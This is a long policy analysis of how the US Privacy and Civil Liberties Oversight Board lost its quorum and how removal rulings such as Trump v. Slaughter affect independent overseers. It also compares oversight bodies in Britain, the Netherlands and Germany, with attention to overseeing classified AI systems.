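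The board was close to losing its quorum even before the removals. Its chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was due to leave on January 29, 2025. Edward Felten's term ended the same day, but he could have stayed for another year. The third Democrat, Travis LeBlanc, had a term until 2028. Without the removals, the board would have had three members until January 2026, then two unless the Senate confirmed someone. Because of the removals, it lost its quorum a year earlier, and one member, from the president's party, was left in charge of the staff.

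### What the law and the 2024 policy allow

Three months before the removals, a board with four members had adopted a policy for periods without a quorum, PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024). Under this policy, the staff and any remaining members can still:

- collect documents and interview officials for projects that a board with a quorum opened
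- publish the results as a "staff report", if every remaining member approves and the report makes clear that no quorum voted on it
- brief Congress on past and current work
- hire staff, if the remaining members agree unanimously

Individual members can also advise the president or testify to Congress, but only for themselves. The policy and the underlying law rule out:

- opening new oversight projects
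- issuing reports or advice in the board's name, including advice on proposed laws
- asking the attorney general for a subpoena
- staff requests to the head of a department for cooperation

The last restriction weakens the board's access to secret records. By law, when an agency unreasonably withholds information, the board can report this to the agency's head, who must generally make the agency comply. Under the policy, the staff can only ask the board's general counsel to raise the matter with the agency's lawyers.

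Even so, the policy leaves the board better off than in its first long gap as a working agency. During that gap, the board had one member and no executive director, and it could not hire staff or issue reports, according to The Day's *Watchdog board that keeps eye on US intelligence agencies barely functions*. Congress dealt with the hiring problem in January 2018. In February 2025 Williams said the board was "in a stronger position than ever before" to work without a quorum, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025), and this seems right compared with the earlier gaps.

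The board's output since then supports Williams. During the 2017–18 gap, it could not send Congress its half-yearly reports, and eventually covered more than two years in a single report. In the 2021–22 gap, staff issued recommendations about a CIA activity. The current gap has produced these staff reports:

- one on the FBI's use of public and commercially available data, which PCLOB (2025) released in November 2025
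- one that found that intelligence agencies had properly carried out a 2022 order on surveillance safeguards, according to MLex's *PCLOB staff finds US implemented proper intelligence policies*
- the April 2026 report on Section 702
- one on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats, from the fall of 2026

But all of this work depends on existing projects, and nobody can open new ones. In Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* (2025), LeBlanc said that the board had also been studying facial recognition in airports and the teams that question travelers at the border. Once the staff finish the old projects, they will have nothing left to report on. For AI, the bar on new projects matters more than the number of reports. If an agency started using a model to flag terrorism suspects in 2026, the staff could examine it only if it fit a project that the board had opened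 by January 2025.

### What the board did with a quorum

The board did its best-known work after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, when it was barely functioning. Franklin, its executive director at the time, later told The Record that the board had almost no staff and sometimes no working phones.

In January 2014 the board reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Intelligence officials had repeatedly credited the program with helping to stop terrorist attacks. The board found no case in which the program had prevented an attack or contributed anything unique, and a majority concluded that the law did not authorize it. The two Republican members dissented from the legal conclusion and from the recommendation to end the program. Congress banned this kind of bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

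In a court brief, the Brennan Center calls the report "instrumental" in that decision. The leaks had already created strong pressure for reform, so Congress might have acted anyway. But the board could check the claim about stopped attacks, which the public could not do. Its first investigations also led the government to declassify more than 100 facts, by the count of David Medine, the board's chairman at the time (Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez, 2025, *Trump's Sacking of PCLOB Members Threatens Data Privacy*).

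Later in 2014 the same members were much more favorable to Section 702. They all agreed that its limits made it a poor tool for spying on political opponents, and they found that it was not a bulk program. Because they had just rejected another NSA program, they were harder to dismiss as either hostile to surveillance or captured by the agencies.

The board's second report on Section 702, in September 2023, split its members three to two along party lines. The report documented many improper FBI searches for Americans' information. The Democrats wanted to require court approval before the FBI searched for that information, which Williams and the other Republican opposed. The Record reported that the findings complicated the Biden administration's campaign to renew the program. When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it tightened the FBI's rules for these searches but did not require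 a warrant, which was closer to the minority's position.

Lawmakers who could not see all the classified evidence learned which facts all five board members accepted and where their disagreement began, which is a good argument for a board with several members.

A quorum does not guarantee good work. In 2021, LeBlanc objected that the board's study of XKEYSCORE, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet traffic, lacked "adequate investigation, analysis, review, or process", according to Federal News Network. Around the same time, civil liberties groups complained that years of the board's work could end in reports that were uninformative or stayed secret.

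### The staff report of April 2026

The board opened its third review of Section 702 in December 2024, while it still had a quorum. Staff finished the work under Williams and published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on April 2, less than three weeks before the program was due to expire. According to a note in the report, no quorum of the board voted on it.

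The staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools. Section 702 information appeared in 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, up from 59% in 2024. From 2021 through 2024, the NSA followed the rules for choosing targets at least 99.82% of the time, and the FBI at least 99.96%. The staff also found that the 2024 reforms had so far improved the FBI's compliance when it searched the data for information about Americans. Each of those searches now gets one review beforehand and two audits afterward.

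The staff worried more than earlier boards had that the government was searching Section 702 data too little. Like some officials in the inspector general's review, they warned that the new rules and penalties might be deterring legitimate FBI searches. They also suggested that the limits on using the data to vet travelers might keep the government from meeting Congress's security goals.

Civil liberties advocates immediately rejected the report. An ACLU lawyer called it the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, noted that Beth Williams had been a Trump appointee at the Justice Department. A board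 spokesperson replied that the board "continues to produce professional staff reports" under rules it had adopted when it had a quorum.

That reply shows the staff had the authority to publish, but it does not answer the charge about independence. Williams was in the minority on Section 702 in 2023. In 2026 the staff needed only her approval, and she published an op-ed urging Congress to renew the program. There is no public evidence that she made the staff change a finding, but readers cannot know which findings Franklin, Felten or LeBlanc would have disputed.

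The factual findings are still useful. Those on FBI searches match what the FISA court and the Justice Department's inspector general had found in 2025, though all three relied heavily on executive-branch reviews. The targeting rates also come from assessments by the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office. The staff also reported an uncomfortable rise in FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

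The conclusions that depend on judgment, such as whether the FBI now searches too little, deserve less trust. A board with members from both parties would probably have argued over that question, and Congress would have seen the argument.

The staff have also criticized an agency. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, their later report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and had little effect on where the bureau's resources went. This is some evidence that the staff don't only defend the government. But criticizing poor management is safer than finding surveillance illegal, which would be a harder test for a member whom the president might fire.

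### Why European data transfers depend on the board

Under European Union law, companies can send personal data freely to another country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects it about as well as the EU does. The EU's top court has struck down two such arrangements with the United States, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. The Commission approved a third, the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

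That approval relies on Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits US electronic surveillance to 12 purposes and gives Europeans a way to complain about misuse of their data. It encouraged the PCLOB to check whether the intelligence agencies' new procedures follow the order, to help choose the judges who hear complaints, and to review how the complaints process works. The board agreed. The order could only encourage these reviews because the board was supposed to be independent. That independence also made the reviews valuable to the Commission.

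In its October 2024 review of the framework, the Commission promised to closely monitor the board's reports and appointments to its vacant seats. Three months later the board lost its quorum. Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez warned that this could contribute to a court striking down the framework, which would push companies such as Meta and Google toward more cumbersome legal arrangements. LeBlanc argued that members whom the president can remove at will cannot give Europeans the assurance they negotiated for.

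The framework was still in place in July 2026, when Williams met the EU's justice commissioner to discuss the board's continuing role in it. The staff report on the 2022 order supplies part of the review that Europe expected. It is weaker evidence than a board report because the administration under review claims the power to dismiss the one member who approved the report's release.

Foreign pressure may have helped the board before. The privacy blogger Dissent (2018) noted in *Senate confirms PCLOB members ahead of Privacy Shield second-annual review* that the Senate restored the board's quorum in October 2018, just before a European review of Privacy Shield. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. This time, no seats have been filled despite 22 months of European concern.

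### Rules that would keep a board working

The board's own gaps offer a rough test of the usual remedies.

Staggered terms are meant to prevent sudden turnover. According to the U.S. Code's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* entry, Congress gave the first members terms of two, three, four, five and six years. But until December 2022, someone who joined late could serve only the rest of the seat's term. In October 2018 the Senate confirmed Felten to a term that ended in January 2019. Starting each term on the day of appointment avoids such shortened terms, though several may then end together. Neither rule fills seats if the Senate stops confirming people.

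Longer holdover service, in which members stay after their terms end, would have prevented the 2021 gap. Aditya Bamzai's term ended in January 2020, and by law he had to leave when that Congress ended a year later. Two more members left in the summer of 2021, before their terms were up. If Bamzai had been allowed and willing to stay until the Senate confirmed a successor, the board would have kept three members throughout. The current rule permits one extra year, which would have kept him only until the end of January 2021. An open-ended rule would give a president who likes a holdover member no reason to nominate anyone else, but for an overseer of secret programs, that seems a smaller risk than having no quorum.

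Lowering the quorum to two would have prevented only 8 of the 50 months without a quorum since 2012, covering the whole 2021–22 gap and about a month of the 2017–18 gap. The two members in 2021 were both Democrats. Congress could require a quorum to include one member from each party, but then either party could stop the board from acting by keeping its seats empty. A quorum of one would have prevented every gap since 2012, and would have made the 2026 staff report an official board report with only one member's agreement.

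Acting members could fill the seats faster. The law that lets presidents name temporary officials does not cover the PCLOB, and extending it as written would be dangerous because a president could fire three members and pick their replacements the same day. A safer design would fix the order of succession in advance. For example, the Senate could confirm an alternate along with each member, and the alternate would automatically step in when the seat became vacant.

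Letting the staff do more without the members would have helped in every period without a quorum. Congress could require staff to carry out certain reviews on a schedule, such as a yearly check of each AI system that flags terrorism suspects, so that they could start without a vote. It could also let staff take disputes over access to the head of an agency, and publish their findings when no members remain. The objection is that unelected employees would then run investigations without any Senate-confirmed members. Limiting staff to reviews that Congress had ordered would largely address this.

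The Senate confirmed Williams to a term that ended on January 29, 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2022), so her extra year runs out on January 29, 2027. If the Senate confirms nobody before then, the board will have no members. The 2024 policy would then forbid staff to publish any oversight reports, and only a board with a quorum can change that policy.

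## Can the law still protect overseers from being fired?

President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in January 2025, and nothing in the board's statute expressly forbade it. Congress could add a rule against such firings, but it would no longer protect officials who exercise executive power. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire the heads of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason.

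Judges still have full protection, because their tenure comes from the Constitution. Bodies that only investigate and report may have some too, because they arguably exercise no executive power. But a judge can act only on matters that reach the court, and an investigative body cannot stop anything. If an executive agency can both investigate secret programs and shut them down, Congress can probably no longer protect its leaders from being fired by the president.

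### The 1935 precedent

For-cause protection means the president may remove an official only for reasons listed in a statute. The classic list, from the 1914 law that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not include disagreeing with the president.

Apart from impeachment, the Constitution does not explain how officials lose their jobs. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could fire a postmaster. Chief Justice William Taft reasoned that presidents must ensure that the laws are carried out, so they must be able to remove the people who carry them out.

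Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a reason. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices unanimously ruled for the estate. They described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" because it filled in the details of laws for Congress and heard cases much as a court would. On that view, the commission used no executive power, so Congress could protect commissioners from being fired. The justices added that people who serve at someone else's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

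In 1958 the Court went further and protected members of the War Claims Commission, which compensated wartime prisoners, although their statute contained no rule about removal. Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to create dozens of independent agencies. The Court began to narrow the exception in 2010 and refused in 2020 to apply it to an agency with a single director.

### What the Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

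In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats, because keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter's lawsuit reached the justices, who ruled against her by six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts gave the reasons in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026):

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so officials who use it are using the president's power.
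2. The power to remove those officials comes with it. The first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first executive departments.
3. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies. All of this is executive work.

Roberts then overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The law firm Mayer Brown concluded in *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) that the decision almost certainly ends removal protection at other regulators, such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

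Roberts's main practical argument was that voters know whom to hold responsible if one person controls the executive branch. He also argued that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to fall under the influence of Congress instead.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution leaves removal rules largely to Congress and the president. She gave the example of the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed public debt. Its members included the chief justice and the vice president, whom the president could not fire from their main jobs. Roberts replied that the president could still have taken them off the commission. Sotomayor also thought that accountability to the president was only one of several values, which included stable and impartial administration.

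Her most relevant point for oversight was that a rule requiring members from both parties means little if the president can fire everyone from one of them. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans, and the PCLOB's recent history also supports her point.

The argument about blame is weak for secret programs, because voters cannot see what went wrong. But the Court's rule depends on the kind of power an official uses and has no exception for secret programs.

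### The exceptions

The Court left three questions open. One concerns the Federal Reserve, whose independence has roots in the early national banks. Another concerns specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

The third matters most for overseers. Roberts wrote that some offices created by Congress have no executive power attached. He cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress do its own work. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, so it had five votes. But he did join an earlier passage in which Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as long as it does not "foist those agencies upon the President".

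Roberts did not mention the PCLOB. Sotomayor complained that the majority had refused to explain the limits of its theory, and a court that must now classify an advisory board has little guidance.

### The fired board members' lawsuit

Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two of the three Democrats removed from the PCLOB, sued in February 2025. The case went to Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who had defended the FISA court's approval rate in 2013. On May 21, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), Walton ruled for them on every point, finding that Congress had meant to protect the members from removal, that the Constitution allowed it to, and that he could order the board to take them back.

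The ruling stood for six weeks. Three appeals judges suspended it on July 1 because they thought the government would probably win, according to the D.C. Circuit's order in *LeBlanc* (2025). The full court declined to reconsider on July 18, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc* case page. In August, 20 states and Arizona's legislature filed a brief supporting the government. On October 1, the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

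The appeal was apparently still undecided on November 13, 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the fired members.

Even if they did, the board would still lack a quorum, because Felten's time to serve has ended and LeBlanc would be only its second member. The case now matters mainly for the rule it sets.

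### Does a silent statute protect anyone?

The appeals court could decide the case without reaching the Constitution, by ruling that Congress never restricted removal in the first place.

Walton relied on the changes Congress made in 2007. Congress dropped the clause about serving at the president's pleasure, deleted a line that placed the board under the president's "general supervision," and told presidents to choose members without regard to party. The Brennan Center also argued in its brief that at-will removal contradicts this design. Congress may also have thought in 2007 that the board could be independent without an explicit removal rule. As Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*, members of the Securities and Exchange Commission had long been independent in practice, although their statute has no removal rule either.

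The appeals judges required "very clear and explicit language" to restrict removal, a standard from 1903 that the Supreme Court had repeated four days before their order. They accepted implied protection only for bodies that decide cases, like the War Claims Commission, and the PCLOB decides none. The Justice Department called it "particularly implausible" that Congress had created a removal restriction while rewriting the statute in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

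Walton gives the better account of what Congress wanted. Lawmakers deleted the "pleasure" clause just after a member had resigned over White House edits, and they would have had little reason to do so if they meant the president to keep the same power. But judges now look for express protection in the statute, so LeBlanc will probably lose on this point. That would harm future overseers less than a ruling that the Constitution forbids the protection, because Congress could add the missing words in one sentence but could not undo a constitutional ruling by statute.

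### Does a board that only advises use executive power?

One argument for protecting the PCLOB is that it lacks all three of the powers Roberts relied on, since it writes no binding rules, decides no cases and sues nobody. It cannot even issue its own subpoenas. It reads, asks questions and publishes, which closely matches the description in *Buckley*.

A December 2025 ruling by the same appeals court helps the case for protecting overseers a little. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025), the judges let Trump fire members of two boards that handle labor and civil service disputes because of the executive power those boards exercised. The PCLOB has far less power than either board, so that reasoning applies less strongly to it.

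On the other side, the statute places the board in the executive branch, and its members report only to the president. The D.C. Circuit concluded that this makes them principal officers, the top rank of appointed officials, whom the president can normally fire at will. The board also advises the president and the agencies while they are developing policy. Presidents have a reasonable claim to choose their own advisers, and an adviser they cannot dismiss looks much like an agency Congress has imposed on them.

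The advisory role is therefore the weakest part of the board's case. A body that investigated agencies and reported only to Congress would fit the exception better. If Congress wants to keep such a body in the executive branch, it could drop the duty to advise the president and write for-cause protection into the statute. That protection might survive, but relying on it would be risky because it would rest on a few sentences in *Slaughter* that the Court has not yet applied to any agency.

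### A body inside Congress

Moving the overseer into the legislative branch would be safer. In *Buckley*, congressional leaders had chosen four of the Federal Election Commission's six voting members. The Court ruled that a commission chosen this way could investigate and report but could not enforce the law. Congress has since created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on this model. Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its 12 members, who hold hearings and publish an annual report. A similar board for classified AI could take over most of what the PCLOB does, and the president could not fire its members.

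The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is another model. The president nominates its head, the comptroller general, after a commission of congressional leaders has recommended candidates. The term is 15 years, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution that gives a reason such as neglect of duty.

Placing an overseer inside Congress means giving up binding power. The overseer could report that a targeting model was unsafe but could not order the military to switch it off. This limit follows from *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), in which the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement in a 1985 deficit law that let the comptroller general determine spending cuts that the president then had to order. The Court reasoned that an official whom Congress can remove is under Congress's control, and Congress may not execute the laws it passes.

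The PCLOB never had that power, so replacing it with a body in Congress would sacrifice little formal authority. In practice, though, the new body would have less access to information. A request from the PCLOB to the NSA stays within the executive branch, while a request from the GAO, Congress's auditor, can become a dispute between two branches. The law already bars the GAO from suing for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Roberts's warning about politics also applies, since the members would depend on party leaders for reappointment.

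Making the body nominally part of Congress is also not enough to protect its members from being fired. The Copyright Office belongs to the Library of Congress, yet the administration has asked the D.C. Circuit to let it remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, while she challenges her firing, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. That office also administers a law that binds the public. A new overseer would be better protected if Congress limited it to investigating and reporting, and gave the president no role in appointing its members.

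### Judges and the people they appoint

Federal judges serve "during good Behaviour", and only Congress can remove them, through impeachment. They can also refuse to approve what the government wants to do, and no other overseer has both that protection and that power.

The Constitution limits judges to cases and controversies, so they cannot go looking for problems by, for example, choosing to inspect the NSA's watchlisting model. Congress could require agencies to seek court approval for more uses of AI, as it did for surveillance. But as such a requirement moves beyond searches and surveillance toward decisions in war, it looks less like a court case and intrudes more on the president's own powers.

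Congress may also let courts appoint "inferior officers", who work under someone else's direction. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a special court appointed independent counsels to investigate senior officials. The attorney general could fire a counsel only for good cause. *Slaughter* did not overrule this decision, but Sotomayor doubted that the majority's reasoning could be limited to principal officers, and the government's lawyer had conceded this at the hearing. A court-appointed inspector of classified AI would have some protection today but might lose it in the next case.

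An engineer who works for a judge on a pending case is safer from being fired, because they help the judge exercise judicial power. But the engineer would have the same limits as the FISA court's amici, who address the questions the judge gives them.

Another option is a tribunal modeled on the Tax Court, with judges who serve fixed terms. The Supreme Court left the status of such courts undecided. The D.C. Circuit's December ruling is discouraging, though, because one of the boards it covered, the Merit Systems Protection Board, lost its protection even though it mostly decides cases.

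### Notice and reasons

A weaker rule lets the president fire an overseer but requires an explanation. Inspectors general are covered by such a rule. Trump broke it when he fired some of them in January 2025, and he did not have to reinstate any.

It is now uncertain whether Congress may impose any waiting period. In *Slaughter*, Roberts endorsed James Madison's view that the legislature has no right "to diminish or modify" the removal power, and a 30-day delay arguably modifies it. A duty to send Congress the reasons after a removal would be easier to defend, because it would not restrict what the president does.

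Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, for cause. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled that the administration should have let her argue her case first, as Bomboy explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026). A hearing is useful to Cook because the president needs a valid reason to remove her. An overseer who serves at will could win every argument at a hearing and still be fired, so the ruling offers little support for protecting such overseers through stronger procedures. The ruling was contested even for the Federal Reserve. The ABA Journal reported that Thomas, in dissent, called it "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch".

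These rules take no power away from the overseer, but the only protection they offer is publicity. Congress could make them more useful by requiring that an overseer's open files go to the intelligence committees on the day the overseer is removed. The executive branch might object to handing over unfinished work. If the requirement survived that objection, firing an overseer would no longer keep an open investigation from Congress.

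### Automatic succession

Congress can also make a firing less rewarding by deciding in advance who takes over the job. The Constitution requires Senate confirmation for principal officers, so a permanent replacement on a board would have to be someone the Senate had already approved, such as an alternate confirmed along with each member. Since *United States v. Eaton* (1898), the Supreme Court has allowed a subordinate to fill in temporarily without confirmation.

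After *Slaughter*, the president could also fire the alternate, and then the next person in line. Each extra firing would attract attention and take time, but a determined president could fire everyone in line in an afternoon. An acting head also tends to have less standing in disputes with an agency.

Succession works best if the career staff who step in are also protected from being fired, but their protection is weakening too. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule exempts "tens of thousands" more positions from civil service safeguards. In June the full Federal Circuit, which hears federal employment appeals, agreed to hear a challenge to firings that the administration based directly on Article II, as Wagner reports in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (2026). If the government wins, a president might be able to remove an overseer's deputies and analysts as easily as its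 head.

### Protected funding

A president who cannot fire overseers may still try to restrict their funding. Sotomayor noted that the White House budget office can often use the budget process to influence agencies' policies.

The Constitution requires Congress to authorize spending by law, but not every year. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's permanent funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve's earnings. Congress could give an overseer of classified AI several years of money at once, or a fixed share of what agencies spend on the systems it checks. Lawmakers would then lose the yearly chance to cut the budget of an overseer that did poor work.

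Guaranteed funding is of little use if the president controls the person who spends it. In February 2025 Russell Vought, Trump's acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next installment. Guaranteed funding would do more for a board inside Congress, because the president could not install someone there to turn it down.

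## Which powers let an overseer stop or change a secret program?

Apart from the FISA court, the American overseers of secret programs can investigate and advise but cannot stop anything. Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Canada each have a body that can refuse certain intelligence operations before they start. Where figures are public, these bodies seldom refuse outright. More often they get an agency to narrow a request or supply missing facts, and they have the most leverage when the agency must apply for renewal.

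Renewal matters even more for AI because an agency can change a model many times after an overseer approves it. None of the four countries designed its system with AI in mind, so their experience is only indirect evidence.

### Seven powers, from weakest to strongest

Most of the examples come from four bodies:

- The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) in Britain has judges who approve surveillance warrants and inspectors who check how agencies use them.
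- The TIB, a three-member Dutch committee, approves operations by the country's civilian and military intelligence services in advance.
- The CTIVD, a separate Dutch body, supervises the same services during and after their operations.
- The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) in Canada reviews secret activities across the government but can only recommend changes.

| Power | A body that holds it | Main limit |
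|---|---|---|
| To be told | IPCO, when informants or undercover officers get permission to commit crimes | The activity goes ahead without its consent |
| To demand records | NSIRA | It cannot see Cabinet secrets |
| To report | NSIRA, including special reports to Parliament | The government can ignore the report |
| To require a written answer | CTIVD, whose reports the minister must answer within six weeks | The answer can be no |
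| To approve in advance | TIB | It relies on the services' description of their plans |
| To suspend | CTIVD, for some cyber and bulk-data operations | The minister can appeal |
| To order data deleted | IPCO, for confidential messages between lawyers and clients | Analysts may already have used the data |

The first four powers leave the decision with the government. In 2024, British authorities notified IPCO's judges of 1,018 people with permission to commit crimes, and the judges could not veto any of the permissions. A duty to answer in writing adds some pressure, because a minister who rejects a finding has to give Parliament reasons that it can challenge.

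The order of the last three is debatable. Advance approval can prevent harm, while suspension usually comes after something has gone wrong. But an overseer who can suspend a program can respond to what the agency does, not just to its plans. Deletion is the strongest because it also takes away what the agency gained by breaking the rules.

Every binding power depends on access to records. In 2023 the British foreign secretary refused to show the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) certain documents, the first such refusal by any authority it oversees. IPCO challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

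### Britain's double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and then a judicial commissioner must approve each warrant for the most intrusive powers. The government calls this the "double lock" in a statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges, examine whether the minister had adequate grounds for finding the warrant necessary and proportionate, much as a court reviews other government decisions.

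The commissioners refused 13 of the roughly 7,200 requests they considered in 2024, or about 0.2%, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Eight of the 13 were for hacking warrants and three were to keep lawyer-client material. In 93 cases the commissioners asked the agency for more information, and they approved most of those requests after the agency explained or revised them. As with the FISA court's approval rate, these figures cannot show whether the commissioners are strict.

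One dispute in the report is about using personal data to train AI models. A 2024 law created lighter rules for large sets of personal data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The government's draft guidance suggested that using data to build and test machine learning models might help a dataset qualify. IPCO agreed that the intended use was relevant, but said that some models might make a dataset less likely to qualify. An agency making such a request will have to satisfy a judicial commissioner that the request has proper limits. This is a useful precedent because the commissioners can examine a model's purpose before an agency trains it.

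The clearest case of IPCO changing a program came from an inspection. In 2022 its inspectors found significant failings in how MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had handled an informant called Agent X. IPCO required immediate and substantial changes, MI5 rewrote its policies and procedures, and inspectors tested the new versions on later visits.

MI5 had also twice falsely assured IPCO, in the same case, that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are, when one of its people had departed from that policy with a BBC journalist. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures" and says that MI5 also gave false evidence to the courts. Requiring both a minister and a judge to approve a warrant adds little protection if they rely on the same false account.

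IPCO has started to ask about AI during inspections. In March 2025, it explained that it mainly wants to know whether AI lets agencies investigate more people and whether it changes the intrusion on privacy (IPCO, 2025). Its questions cover tools that help prepare warrant applications or analyze data obtained under warrants, including AI features inside ordinary software. The AI chapter of the 2024 annual report sets out this framework but gives no findings about any particular system. A tool that selects military targets would fall outside the framework unless it used data from these surveillance powers.

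### The Dutch split and its disputes

In the Netherlands, a minister approves each use of an intrusive power, and the TIB then decides whether that approval was lawful. Two of its three members have long experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. They check whether the operation is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the request meets the law's formal requirements. If they find the approval unlawful, the operation cannot start.

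The TIB refuses requests much more often than the British judges. In 2025 it ruled on 4,615 requests and found 206 of them unlawful (4.5%), up from 3.6% the year before, according to its annual report. The services revised and resubmitted nearly 70% of the rejected requests, and the TIB then approved them. That left 60 requests (1.3% of the total), which the services either dropped or failed to get approved on a second attempt.

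Some refusals reflected poor paperwork. The TIB considered more than a quarter of the civilian service's rejections avoidable, and linked them partly to the service's decision to cut back its internal legal checks. Other refusals concerned the substance of the requests, often because the services wanted to use their powers on people or companies that posed no threat but might have information about someone who did. The TIB allows this in some circumstances, but not on the scale the services wanted.

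The division of work between the TIB and the CTIVD has caused several disputes. Before the law changed in 2024, both services complained that the 2017 law hindered them, as TIB (2025) recalled in a letter to parliament. Hackers working for foreign states switch servers quickly, and the services did not want to seek new approval each time. The government proposed replacing some advance approvals with supervision during the operation. Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 over the plan.

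The change took effect in July 2024 as a temporary law on cyber operations and bulk data. For some powers, the TIB no longer rules in advance. Instead, the CTIVD can make binding rulings during or after an operation. According to a CTIVD annual report, ministers can appeal binding decisions by either body to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

Despite the argument over the temporary law, it applied to only 70 of the requests that the TIB handled in 2025. The TIB rejected three of them, all from the military service, and the defense minister appealed one rejection. In May 2025 the Council of State annulled that rejection because the TIB had misunderstood how much the minister had approved and how the service would reduce the data. The TIB then had to decide on the request again.

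That result is a good argument for appeals, since the TIB had the facts wrong. But the TIB now writes much longer decisions in case a minister challenges them, and it says this has delayed some operations. It had 17 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €2.15 million.

In another case, the TIB expected to reject the renewal of an operation that had run for years. It worried that stopping the operation during an appeal could harm national security, so it suggested that the service file a second request under the older law. The TIB rejected the first request and approved the second, so the operation continued. This suggests that an approving body can come to feel responsible for keeping an operation going, though the decisions may also have been a sensible reading of two different laws.

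The TIB and CTIVD now want a single overseer to handle approval, supervision and complaints. Their work overlaps more and more, and the 2017 law did not let them share findings, which the temporary law allows. The government appears to have accepted the idea of a single overseer as part of a new intelligence law planned for the summer of 2028, though the details are unsettled.

In 2022, the CTIVD published a review of software that the services used to collect information from public online sources. This software is closely related to AI, but the review did not test how often a model makes mistakes.

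### Germany's court-like council

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service. The judges struck down the existing rules, partly because independent oversight was too weak. They required a court-like body that could make final decisions and a second body that could check the BND's work on its own initiative.

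Parliament responded by creating the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022 and includes both parts. Six members with careers as senior federal judges rule on important surveillance measures before the surveillance starts. A parliamentary panel elects these judges for 12 years. A separate staff inspects what the BND does and can object to practices it considers illegal. If neither the BND nor the Chancellery, which supervises it, fixes the problem, the judges decide.

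This avoids one weakness of the Dutch system, because inspectors who find a problem can take it to colleagues with binding power. The council reports mainly to a parliamentary panel that meets in secret, so there is little public evidence of how well the council works in practice, including how often it refuses a request, which BND programs it has changed or whether it has examined the BND's use of AI. The 2020 ruling is still strong evidence that a court can force a government to create binding oversight, though it rests on German constitutional rights that have no clear American equivalent for foreigners abroad.

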